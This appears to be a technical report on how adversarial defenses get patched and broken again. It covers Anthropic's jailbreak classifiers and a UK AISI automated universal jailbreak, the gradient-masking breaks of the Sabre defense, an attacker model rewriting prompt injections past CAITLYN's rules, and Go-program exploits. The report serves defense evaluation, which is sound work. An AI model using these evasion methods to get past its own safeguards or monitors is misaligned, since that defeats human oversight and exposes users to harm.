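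Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's output. This is plausible for a model whose parameters stay secret. Attackers easily steered the activations that the honeypot detector read, but they could follow the gradient, which Claude's users can't do. The argument matters because the larger classifier never checks an exchange if the probe's score stays low.

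### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty program in which testers attacked all four designs. Their main measure is the vulnerability discovery rate, the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. An attack counts as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The testers estimated the times to discovery themselves.

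| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Queries by testers | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |
| Answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean hours to discovery | 27 (those four only) | 50–65 | 33 | 30 |
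| Shortest time, hours | under 30 | under 30 | under 30 | 30 |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |

The range for the exchange classifier is an inference. One of its two vulnerabilities took 100 hours to find. The other must have taken less than 30, because the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, at 30 hours.

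The final system clearly saves a lot of computation, but its effect on refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 extra refusals) and from classifiers trained on a different list. In the table, the old design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. These figures include justified refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake must be somewhat lower.

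### How far to trust the robustness figures

The apparent steady progress in discovery rates rests on very few discoveries. The first and last systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If every query to either system had been equally likely to uncover one, the final system would have had at most one about 15% of the time. The matching figure for the exchange classifier against the old design is about 25%. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that favourable would happen by chance about 4% of the time. All three read the whole exchange, so the evidence is reasonably good that doing so helped, but it is too thin to rank them. These calculations are also generous, because they treat discoveries as independent, and one tester with a good idea may well find several vulnerabilities.

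The test also changed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that worked on only some questions. They gave testers sample questions with grading guides, which should have made attacks easier. They also stopped charging queries against a fixed credit. People who can query freely may send more queries for each vulnerability they find, which would lower the discovery rate even if the defense were no stronger. Each system also guarded a different model or faced different testers. Anthropic designed the defense, ran the program and graded the results.

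However, the people in the program had good reason to adapt. They attacked the actual system and could change their approach after each refusal. This is a much better test than rerunning the jailbreaks of 2025, and few of the image defenses in this report were tested in a similar way. The program also recorded how much work an attack took, which is closer to what a defender wants to know than the success rate on a fixed set of attacks.

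One tester found the only serious vulnerability in the final system in 30 hours, while all testers together spent about 1,736 hours. For a defender worried about one talented attacker, the 30 hours is the more relevant figure, because the total includes the time of testers who didn't succeed.

### Independent tests and changes during 2026

Experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The cascade's zero in the table therefore covers only what participants in the program found, and the final system's count may be zero partly because it has received less attention.

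UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* provided stronger evidence in February 2026. It reports a fully automated black-box attack that produced a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty standard. UK AISI does not identify the version it attacked, so it is unclear whether the result counts against the 2026 amendment. The attack took months of research to develop, and running it took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

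A person typing prompts is unlikely to find a vulnerability that turns up once per 198,000 queries, but a program can send that many cheaply. Somebody noticing hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries would stop it, so UK AISI recommends monitoring for patterns across many interactions, because better classifiers alone may not be enough. The same attack also defeated OpenAI's input classifier, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific countermeasures.

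The general trend favours defenders. UKTN (2025) reported that in a UK AISI study, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable, however.

Anthropic also amended its classifiers that block help with cyberattacks in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of a new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained against. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This is more reassuring, but it is Anthropic's own account and includes no figures.

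Some failures came from how the classifiers were deployed, not from how well they recognised attacks. During the 2025 bounty, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this error. A larger gap came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an Anthropic risk report disclosed that the biological-weapons classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026.

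## Amendments that mislead the attack's gradient: the four versions of Sabre

People attacking Claude's classifiers have to work without a gradient. Researchers attacking an image defense usually have one, but their results are unreliable if the code computes it incorrectly. In *Sabre*, Diallo and Patras (2024) proposed a defense that filters an image by frequency, which separates broad shapes from fine detail, and then reconstructs a cleaner image for the classifier. Sabre isn't a detector, because it cleans inputs and never rejects them, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a defense being repeatedly amended. The security conference IEEE S&P accepted the paper for 2024, and Carlini (2024) attacked four successive versions of the code in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Each time, the standard attack failed because the code gave it a misleading gradient, and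 a very small change to the code made the attack work.

### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

Athalye and colleagues trace gradient masking to random draws, very long chains of computation, steps with no useful slope (such as rounding), and numerical faults that produce a wrong slope. Seven of the nine defenses they examined from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 relied on such effects. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

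Suppose a defense cleans the image x with a function g and gives the result to the classifier f. The forward pass computes the label f(g(x)). The backward pass uses the chain rule to compute the slope of the loss, multiplying the slope of the classifier's loss at g(x) by the slope of g. If the slope of g is zero, the product is zero too, however vulnerable the classifier is, and PGD doesn't change the image.

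Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) changes only the second pass, where it replaces g with a smooth function that behaves roughly the same way. Many cleaning steps return an image close to the one they received, so the simplest substitute is a function that changes nothing and has a slope of 1. The attacker then uses

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x).

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to 0 (black) or 1 (white), with the cutoff at 0.5, and the classifier would be more wrong if a pixel at 0.45 were white. The defense rounds that pixel to 0, and the true slope is zero because a tiny change to 0.45 still gives 0. With BPDA, the attacker sees that a higher value would help and raises the pixel by 0.02 per step, to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51. At 0.51 it rounds to 1, so the classifier receives a white pixel. Each step is only approximately right, so BPDA often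 needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

A wrong gradient can make an attack miss adversarial examples, but any it finds are real, because success depends only on how the complete defense responds to the finished image. The attacker may therefore compute the direction of each step in any way, and changing the backward pass is fair even if the new gradient is mathematically wrong. For the same reason, one successful attack outweighs many failed ones.

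Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses from 2018, shows how badly a defender can misjudge a design when the attack's gradient is poor. It turns each pixel value into a list of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers built a special attack for these lists and trained the model to resist it. Athalye and colleagues attacked the trained model with BPDA instead and found it significantly weaker than a model trained against ordinary PGD without the encoding. Adding the encoding had made the defense worse because the model had learned to resist a weak attack.

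### The first version of Sabre

Sabre's original evaluation code wrapped the defense in BPDA, although the defense already had a usable gradient. Carlini removed the wrapper with a one-line fix, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

BPDA can severely weaken an attack that doesn't need it. Suppose a filter replaces each of two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's loss has a slope of 3 for the first filtered pixel and −1 for the second. Each original pixel contributes half of its value to each filtered pixel, so the true slope for both originals is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and the attacker should raise both. BPDA with the simplest substitute ignores the averaging and uses 3 and −1 directly. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so it raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount. Their average stays the same, so the classifier's input doesn't change,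 however many steps PGD takes.

The example is much simpler than Sabre's filter, but it shows how a model with no protection can look robust. It also shows why the name of the attack used in an evaluation is weak evidence of robustness, since BPDA was developed to defeat gradient masking but caused it in this case.

### Signs that the original evaluation was faulty

The published results already gave reason to suspect gradient masking. In the original paper, accuracy was sometimes higher under attack than without it. A competent attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 ordinary images right and 85 of the attacked ones, the attack has corrected more mistakes than it has caused. Either the gradient is wrong or the attack is failing for some other reason.

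Athalye and colleagues had described several similar contradictions six years earlier:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps, though the longer attack has every opportunity the shorter one has.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. With thermometer encoding, adversarial examples made on a different model did more harm than the designers' own white-box attack.
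- Allowing more distortion doesn't increase the success rate, though every change allowed under the smaller bound is also allowed under the larger one.
- An attack with no distortion bound still fails on some images. An unrestricted attacker could simply replace the truck with a photograph of a frog.
- Random guessing within the bound finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed.

Some claims can be ruled out without running an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5, every image can become the same uniform gray. No classifier can then tell which digit an image originally showed, so its accuracy on ten equally common labels cannot exceed 10%. Rounding the pixels doesn't help, because an attacker can set each pixel of a gray image to 0.49 or 0.51 so that rounding produces any black-and-white picture the attacker wants, as Xu, Evans and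 Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing*.

None of these checks can show that an evaluation is sound. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the signs may not cover every case of gradient masking, and a gradient that is only somewhat wrong could produce ordinary-looking results. But the checks take very little effort, and a reviewer can apply several of them to the numbers in a paper without running any code.

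### The second version: rounding with a reversed slope

Diallo and Patras responded to the first break by rounding the pixel values, a step the original paper had not described. From then on, the code implemented a different defense from the one in the paper, so a good result for the code would not have supported the paper's claims.

The new component's code also contained an error, which gave the rounding step a slope that pointed backwards. In the earlier example of a pixel at 0.45, an attack with this slope would lower the value to 0.43 and then 0.41, each step taking it further from the cutoff it needed to cross. Carlini changed one more line to correct the direction.

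This time, the amended Sabre kept substantial protection on MNIST, where the corrected attack succeeded 21% of the time. However, attacks succeed only 13% of the time against plain rounding, a much older and simpler defense, so there is no sign that Sabre's filtering contributed to the protection.

The 13% probably comes from Xu and colleagues' 2017 work on feature squeezing, in which they rounded MNIST images to black and white. They attacked 100 images with an iterative method closely related to PGD, allowing changes of about 0.30. Rounding raised accuracy on the attacked images from 9% to 87% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

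It works so well because handwritten digits are nearly black and white. A change of 0.30 cannot move a pixel across the cutoff if the pixel starts below 0.20 or above 0.80. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to 0 and another 8% are close to 1. That leaves the attacker about a tenth of the pixels, or some 78 of an image's 784.

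The comparison between 21% and 13% suggests that Sabre showed no advantage over plain rounding, but it doesn't establish that Sabre was worse. Carlini's attack took the rounding into account, while the attacker in the 2017 test didn't know about it. An informed attacker would presumably do better than 13% against plain rounding too. With only 100 images, chance alone also leaves a range of roughly 8% to 21% around the older figure.

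The MNIST result is also weak evidence about photographs, whose pixel values are spread over the whole range. Rounding those values to black and white would destroy too much information, so Xu and colleagues used finer levels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the same kind of attack rose only from 8% to 13% with 32 levels per colour, and to 29% with 16 levels, even though the attack changed each value by no more than about two brightness levels out of 255. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) likewise concludes that rounding defenses are effective only on some datasets, such as MNIST.

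Carlini had to train his own model to attack the second version's CIFAR-10 defense. His training could have differed from Diallo and Patras's in a way that made the model weaker, so this result deserves less weight than an attack on a model they supplied.

### The third and fourth versions

Carlini posted his paper on 6 May 2024. Diallo and Patras then changed the defense again, and by 1 July Carlini had added attacks on the later versions.

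The third version still rounded its inputs, but the rounding step had a slope of zero. This slope is mathematically correct, unlike the reversed one, but it gives the attack no usable gradient. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the standard attack was 90%, about what one would expect if the attack had barely changed the images.

Carlini disabled the line of code that did the rounding while the attack ran, so the search no longer met the flat slope that rounding creates, and accuracy fell to 0%. This method works if most of the useful changes found without rounding survive once it is restored. On photographs they often do, because rounding to fairly fine levels alters each value only slightly. The attack required no new idea, since BPDA had dealt with steps like this since 2018.

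This version is the clearest case of gradient masking among the four. A programmer checking the code for errors could have found the unnecessary wrapper or the reversed slope, but would have missed the zero slope, and the evaluation would still have been wrong by 90 percentage points.

The fourth version dropped the rounding. Carlini reversed the attack's step, subtracting the change PGD would normally add, and accuracy fell to 4%. If the gradient had been noise, reversing the step would have worked no better than following it. The gradient therefore contained the information the attacker needed, but with the wrong sign. A tester can check for this fault by running the attack in both directions, and if the reversed attack does better, the ordinary one cannot be trusted.

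The 4% is only an upper limit on the fourth version's accuracy under attack, since more steps or several starting points might have reduced it further. Dropping the rounding also removed the only component shown to help on MNIST. The remaining defense was presumably close to the first version's filter, whose accuracy had already fallen to 0%.

An attacker facing the later versions of Sabre had to find a faulty line of code and change it. This took skill, but once Carlini had published the change, other attackers could copy it with no extra distortion or queries and hardly any extra computation. Rounding on MNIST, unlike the faulty line, makes attacks harder in a lasting way, because so few pixels can cross the cutoff that an attacker is limited even with the correct gradient.

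### The authors' replies

Diallo and Patras replied to an advance copy of part of Carlini's paper, so they did not address the later breaks. Their replies concern adaptive attacks, the threat model (what the attacker may know and do) and the removal of noise.

Whether the attack was adapted to the defense matters little for the first break, because Carlini only removed a special step from the attack and let ordinary gradient descent use the defense's own gradient. Disputing the threat model is generally more reasonable, since a defense may be useful against attackers who cannot read it. But the original evaluation already assumed access to the model, because it used BPDA, which computes gradients through the classifier. Correcting that calculation gives the attacker no new access.

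Sabre was meant to remove noise, and the attacks test this directly. A filter may well remove the noise from attacks that ignore it, but it must also meet the harder requirement that no small change survives filtering and still fools the classifier. An accuracy of 0% means the attack found such a change for every image that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly.

Diallo and Patras did not verify the final adversarial examples against Sabre, and they do not appear to have published a later statement about them. In the honeypot case, Shan's team confirmed that the attackers' images evaded the team's original detector, which settled any doubt about the conversion of the code. Sabre's examples could be checked just as simply, by running the finished images through the unmodified defense, checking that they stay within the distortion bound, and counting the wrong labels. This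 requires no gradient and no agreement about the right attack.

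## Amendments fitted to the published attack

Developers can also retrain a broken detector on the inputs that got through, or write rules that match them. The amended detector almost always stops those inputs, but whether it stops the attacker's next ones depends on what it learned from the earlier ones.

Suppose the published attack changes most pixels of an image by eight brightness levels, the maximum allowed, which leaves a fine grain of a characteristic strength. A detector retrained on such images can catch all of them by measuring the grain. But an attacker who changes each pixel by only four levels may still fool the classifier, and the detector may miss the image because its grain is different.

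More samples help only if they cover what the attacker might do instead. If the attacker can change each colour value by up to eight levels in either direction, each value has up to 17 possible settings, so a small colour photograph with 3,072 values has up to 17^3072, or about 10^3780, permitted variants. Even a million samples are a tiny fraction of these, and they protect against the rest only if successful attacks share a feature that the attacker can't avoid.

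### A fixed set of attacks, or new ones at every step

Let A be a set of adversarial examples that somebody made against the old detector. Training on a fixed set looks for parameters θ that minimize

Σ L(g_θ(x′), "attack"), summed over all x′ in A,

usually alongside honest inputs labelled as honest. The parameters change throughout training but A does not. By the end, the detector recognizes attacks on a version of itself that no longer exists. The MNIST classifier retrained with an extra class for attacks, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017, had this problem.

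Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard uses new attacks at every step. For a classifier f, it looks for

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current parameters, updates the parameters on the resulting adversarial examples, and then discards those examples. If the model starts to rely on the strength of the grain, the next batch of attacks can exploit that. With ten PGD steps per batch, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

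Regenerating the attacks helps only if they are strong, and those used to train thermometer encoding were weak. The method also covers only the changes the training attack is allowed to make, so a model trained at ε = 8/255 has no particular protection at 16/255.

Many defenders take an approach between these two extremes and work in rounds. They amend the defense, wait for new attacks or generate them, and amend it again. The attacks stay fixed within each round.

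### CAITLYN and the 38 evasions

CAITLYN is a recent system that automates such rounds to protect agents (language models that use tools) from prompt injection. One part scans incoming text with quick rules and then with a language model. When an attack gets through, a second part uses a language model to write a new rule. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026, *CAITLYN*) tested the system on 200 new attacks hidden in files, search results and web pages.

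Before any update, between 77.0% and 79.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. CAITLYN then made 77 attempts to write rules from its failures on half of the cases. Of these, 59 produced no acceptable rule. The other 18 produced 24 rules, and a filter against overly broad rules removed all but four. With those four in place, the success rate fell to about 39%.

The results behind this average differed sharply across the nine families of attack. In three families, success fell from nearly 100% to between 0% and 4%, including on cases that the rule writer had not received. In four others, between 83% and 100% of attacks still worked. Attacks in the last two families had never succeeded, even against unprotected agents. The rules therefore generalized to new cases within some families, but hardly at all from one family to another.

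Liang and colleagues then tested the four rules against an attacker that could read them. A language model rewrote 113 attacks that CAITLYN had blocked. It had up to five tries per attack, and after each try it was told only whether the scan had blocked the text. It had to keep the attack's original target, such as a particular address. In 50 cases the rules matched the target itself, so no permitted rewrite could succeed. Of the remaining 63 attacks, 38 got past the scan.

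Liang and colleagues gave those 38 texts back to CAITLYN, which added one rule. The updated system caught all 38, but false positives rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. They conclude that the update process "rapidly closes" such gaps.

Supporting that conclusion would require another round of rewriting, and Liang and colleagues report none after the update. Their test cannot replace it, because CAITLYN accepts a new rule only if it matches every sample that prompted it, so any accepted rule would have caught all 38. The result does show that the system could find such a rule without flagging many harmless texts, which is useful to know because most of its earlier attempts had failed. But a list of the 38 texts would also have caught them all with no false positives, and an attacker could have evaded it by changing a word.

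Because the rule had to match these 38 texts, catching them all doesn't tell us its miss rate on other attacks. If they had been new texts drawn at random from a population of attacks, the same result would have meant, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 8% on that population. Even a low miss rate on random texts would not show how well the rule works once an attacker reads it and rewrites again.

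The four original rules suggest what such an attacker might do. They match single-line text within a certain length range that contains a varied mix of characters and a particular form of command. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that rules this precise are easy to evade by rewriting the text, and they present the record of how CAITLYN derived the rules as evidence "of traceability, not of generalization".

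The gain was also modest in a separate experiment with held-out attacks. When CAITLYN received the nine families one after another, its detection rate on 100 unseen cases rose from 16% to 30%, with no increase in false positives. Ten of the 14 additional detections came from one of the families that had never succeeded against any agent. When CAITLYN received all its failures at once, it found no acceptable rule, because the attacks had too little in common.

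### Go programs, 2024

A 2024 study tested several defenses for programs that play the board game Go against further rounds of attack. The attack is a style of play that leads the programs into blunders. The programs choose moves and have nothing to reject, so they are not detectors, but the case is still useful because researchers could train a new opponent against each amended program and count its wins.

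The original attack, from 2023, won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacking opponent was weak enough for amateurs to beat, but it got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against it:

- Training on examples. KataGo's developer had added hand-made positions from the attack to the program's practice games. These made up a few tenths of a percent of the games at most.
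- Training in rounds. Over nine rounds, the program played 18% of its practice games against a frozen copy of the latest opponent, after which a new opponent trained against the improved program.
- A different network. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process the board.

The attackers could query each program's network but could not read its parameters or use its gradient. The table gives the attackers' win rates. A "visit" is one step of the search that the defending program runs before it moves, so more visits mean stronger play.

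| Defense | Original attack | Newly trained opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | 0% | 91% at 512 visits, 65% at 4,096 |
| The same, with more examples added | not given | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Training in rounds | a few percent | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Different network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The opponent that won 91% of its games had found a new trick that made the program give away two stones for no reason. This opponent needed 6% as much computation as the program it beat. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this trick, and of a newer version of the ring attack, to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent that built a larger ring and won 56% of its games even when KataGo searched very deeply.

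Training in rounds made attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the last opponent from the training rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter of the computation spent on the defending program.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or arrangement of stones inside it. People find these differences minor and defend against all the variants about equally well. The programs had learned to handle the rings they had practised against, but not rings in general. Adding rounds also takes a lot of computation, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the program to resist them.

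*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in language-model defenses. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses tested. In the original evaluations, which often used fixed attacks, success rates were mostly near zero.

### How often software fixes have the same fault

A fix for a software vulnerability can also stop only the exploit that prompted it. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using two AI agents on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote a working exploit, and the other changed the program until that exploit failed. The first agent then attacked the changed program. The researchers counted a new exploit only if it worked when their system ran it.

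In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a fix that had blocked the original exploit. Later fixes were no safer, and the agent got past 15 of the next 41, then 8 of 15, then 4 of 8. With four different language models in the two roles, the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47%.

Iranmanesh and colleagues call the 41% an upper bound because their system did not check whether each new exploit used a different route or only a variation of the old one. The distinction hardly matters to someone relying on the fix, since the program was still open to attack.

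Iranmanesh and colleagues also measured the benefit of giving the repairing agent an exploit separately from the benefit of attacking the repaired program. They scored the final fixes on exploits that neither agent had seen. When the repairing agent had only a description of the problem, its fixes blocked an average of 78.1% of these exploits. When it had one working exploit to test against, its fixes blocked 80.9%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Repeated attacks on the repaired program raised the figure to 84.7%, a further gain that was statistically reliable. In one case, the exploit focused the agent on a single route, and its fix was narrower than the one it had produced without the exploit.

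People also make incomplete fixes. The official fixes for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities left gaps that Iranmanesh and colleagues could demonstrate. The projects later closed 14 such gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the first fix.

The comparison with detectors is loose, since the 41% depends on these agents and programs. If anything, software should be easier, because a programmer can often state exactly what a program must refuse and check for it in one place, whereas nobody can write down which images a detector should reject.

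### When repeated repair is enough

Defenders who amend in rounds hope that the attacks will eventually run out. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, set out conditions under which that happens. Their model starts with a fixed set of N possible attacks, some of which the defense already blocks, and makes three assumptions:

- Repairs work. If somebody reports an attack, the defense blocks it by the next round.
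- Protection lasts. Once the defense blocks an attack, it always will.
- Discovery continues. In every round, each attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being found.

A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any attack survives is no greater than the sum of these probabilities, so

P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t.

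The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the defense eventually blocks every attack. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, 991 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that all of them have been found. A million attacks would take only 1,682 rounds with the same chance per round.

The second figure is misleading, because a tester is unlikely to keep a 1% chance of finding each attack when there are a million of them. If each round instead tests one attack chosen at random from 1,000, and each repair blocks only that attack, blocking all of them takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the same attacks fall into ten families of 100, and each repair blocks a whole family, the average is about 29 rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on how many attacks each repair blocks. With 10^3780 variants of one photograph, repairs that each block a single input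 would never cover them all.

The conclusion also weakens if the set of attacks keeps growing, as it does when a language model accepts longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defense still eventually blocks any particular attack, but it may never block all of them at the same time. Suppose the defense blocks attack 1 after round 1, attack 2 after round 2, and so on. After round 500, an attacker can still use attack 501.

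Real detectors violate all three assumptions to some degree. Repairs often fail, as 59 of CAITLYN's 77 attempts did. Majumdar and Chavan show that failed repairs slow the process without stopping it, provided they do no harm and each attempt keeps some minimum chance of success. With a randomized detector, though, it is hard to tell whether a repair worked, because a single attack may have been blocked by chance.

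Lasting protection is harder to achieve. Retraining changes a detector's response to every input, including attacks it used to catch. Rules are more stable, but CAITLYN retires unused ones, so an attacker could reuse an old attack once its rule is gone.

False positives can also weaken older protection. CAITLYN's last update raised the false positive rate by 1.6 percentage points. Another increase of that size would bring the rate to 3.6%, and a second would exceed the operator's limit if that limit were 5%. The operator would then have to loosen or remove older rules, which would again allow attacks that are treated as permanently blocked in the model.

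The discovery assumption suits a tester who searches widely, but an attacker will look for whatever the tester is least likely to find. If the attacker then uses that attack quietly, the defender won't know what to repair.

### The case for a quick, narrow fix

A narrow amendment can still be worth making if many attackers copy the published attack. Copying an attack often takes much less effort than developing one, as with UK AISI's automated jailbreak and Carlini's changes to Sabre's code.

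Suppose a service receives 1,000 attacks a day, 950 of them copies of one published prompt. A rule that blocks the prompt takes one day to write, while a broader amendment takes 30. Adding the rule first stops 950 attacks a day for 29 days, or 27,550 in total. The other 50 attacks a day continue, and some copiers may switch to a rewritten prompt.

The second half of Majumdar and Chavan's model supports speed in a more general way. The defender first chooses how fast to find weaknesses, at rate m, and how fast to repair a system after an attacker gets in, at rate μ. The attacker sees both rates and decides how hard to search. The attacker's best choice gives a chance of compromise of

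p = 1 − √(mμ/θ),

or zero if mμ is at least θ. Here θ grows with the attacker's reward and the productivity of the search, and falls with its cost. A compromise lasts 1/μ on average.

In Majumdar and Chavan's baseline, where m = μ = 1 and θ = 4, the chance of compromise is 50% and the expected time spent compromised is 0.5 units. Doubling the repair rate lowers the chance to 29% and the expected time to about 0.15 units. The chance falls because a successful attack is now worth less to the attacker. At four times the original rate, the attacker no longer gains by attacking. The exact figures mean little, since Majumdar and Chavan chose the parameters for illustration and give no data on how often real attackers reuse known attacks.

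The model also assumes that a repair ends the attacker's access. A narrow rule stops an attacker who can only copy the published attack, but CAITLYN's rewriter got past the rules in 38 of 63 cases within five tries. Against attackers who can rewrite, adding rules faster raises the real repair rate very little, and each rule causes more false alarms for honest users. An operator can limit these false alarms by removing a narrow rule once a broader amendment blocks the same attack, or once people have stopped using that attack.

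## How to test an amended detector

A test of an amended detector should measure how much more effort an attacker now needs to get the same result. Much of the advice here comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019), which includes a checklist for testing defenses. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the checklist blindly, because a worthless defense could probably pass every item.

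### Five steps, in order

1. Freeze the code and the claim. The developers publish the exact code and trained model they tested, along with a claim that an experiment could refute, such as "at most 10% attack success after detection". If the code keeps changing, as Sabre's did, nobody can say which version an attack has broken. Publishing the trained model also saves work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses they studied in 2018 as they did attacking them.
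2. State what the attacker knows, how much an input may change and how many tries are allowed. A success rate means little without these limits, and attackers need them to know what would count as a break.
3. Rerun the old attack on both versions. It should still beat the old version, or else the tester's copy of the attack is faulty. If it also beats the amended version, the amendment has failed and testing can stop. If the amended version blocks it, the tester has learned only that the next step is worth doing.
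4. Design a new attack on the added part. The tester asks why the amendment stops the old attack and changes the attack to deal with that reason, for example by averaging over random draws.
5. Compare the two versions at the same false positive rate. Any detector can stop more attacks by rejecting more of everything.

Comparing the two detectors at the same false positive rate can erase an apparent improvement. Suppose the best attack succeeds 60% of the time against the old detector and 40% against the amended one, but the old detector wrongly rejects 5% of honest inputs and the amended one rejects 9%. When the tester adjusts the amended detector's threshold to bring its false positive rate down to 5%, the attack succeeds 58% of the time, almost as often as against the old detector.

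*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language-model agents, reports that StackOne, a rival defense, began to reject more of the agent's actions when attackers adapted to it. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks.

A measured false positive rate is an estimate. If a detector wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 benign inputs, the true rate could be between about 4% and 6.5%. Testers should set both thresholds on the same large set of benign inputs, and check them on inputs that nobody used to tune the detector.

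### Choosing the attacker

The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter as much as the distortion bound. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attacks on the language model GPT 5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time with fifteen. Fifteen independent attempts at 3.1% would have given about 38%, so some of the test cases probably resist repeated attempts much better than others. The fifteen-attempt rate can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate, so a tester who expects repeated attacks has to measure it.

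There is less reason to limit the attacker's computation. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker can run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* likewise does not count it in the amended honeypot detector's favour that its tests used 10,000 steps.

A recent benchmark for web agents, which are language models that browse websites for a user, offers a useful design for such tests. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, place misleading pop-ups on copies of real web pages and test each defense against three kinds of attack:

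- Fixed attacks use the same pop-ups against every defense.
- Adaptive attacks come from someone who knows how the defense works but cannot read its parameters. This attacker rewrites the pop-up over as many as ten rounds of feedback.
- Transferred attacks reuse pages that worked against a different agent, without sending any queries to the new one.

For defenses that raise an alarm, an attack counts only if the agent completes the harmful action before the first alarm.

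All three kinds of attack are suitable for testing an amended detector. The fixed attack is the published one, and the adaptive attack is the new one on the added part. For the transferred attack, the tester can collect inputs that beat the old version and submit them unchanged to the amended one. If many still get through, attackers don't need access to the new version to beat it.

### Isolating the added part

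Suppose an amended detector compares a random 5% of a model's neurons with a stored signature, and the attack's success rate after detection falls from 90% to 40%. The randomness may have made adversarial examples harder to find, or it may only have disrupted this attack.

Testers can find out by switching the randomness off. They pick one sample of neurons, use it for every input and let the attacker know which neurons it contains. Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack that fails even under these conditions is probably not working and needs repair. Once it succeeds, the testers restore the randomness little by little and check that the success rate starts to fall. An invented set of results might look like this:

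| Samples of neurons in use | Draws averaged per step | Attack success after detection |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed and known | 1 | 92% |
| Two, chosen at random | 2 | 91% |
| Ten, chosen at random | 10 | 88% |
| A new sample for every input | 1 | 40% |
| A new sample for every input | 20 | 85% |

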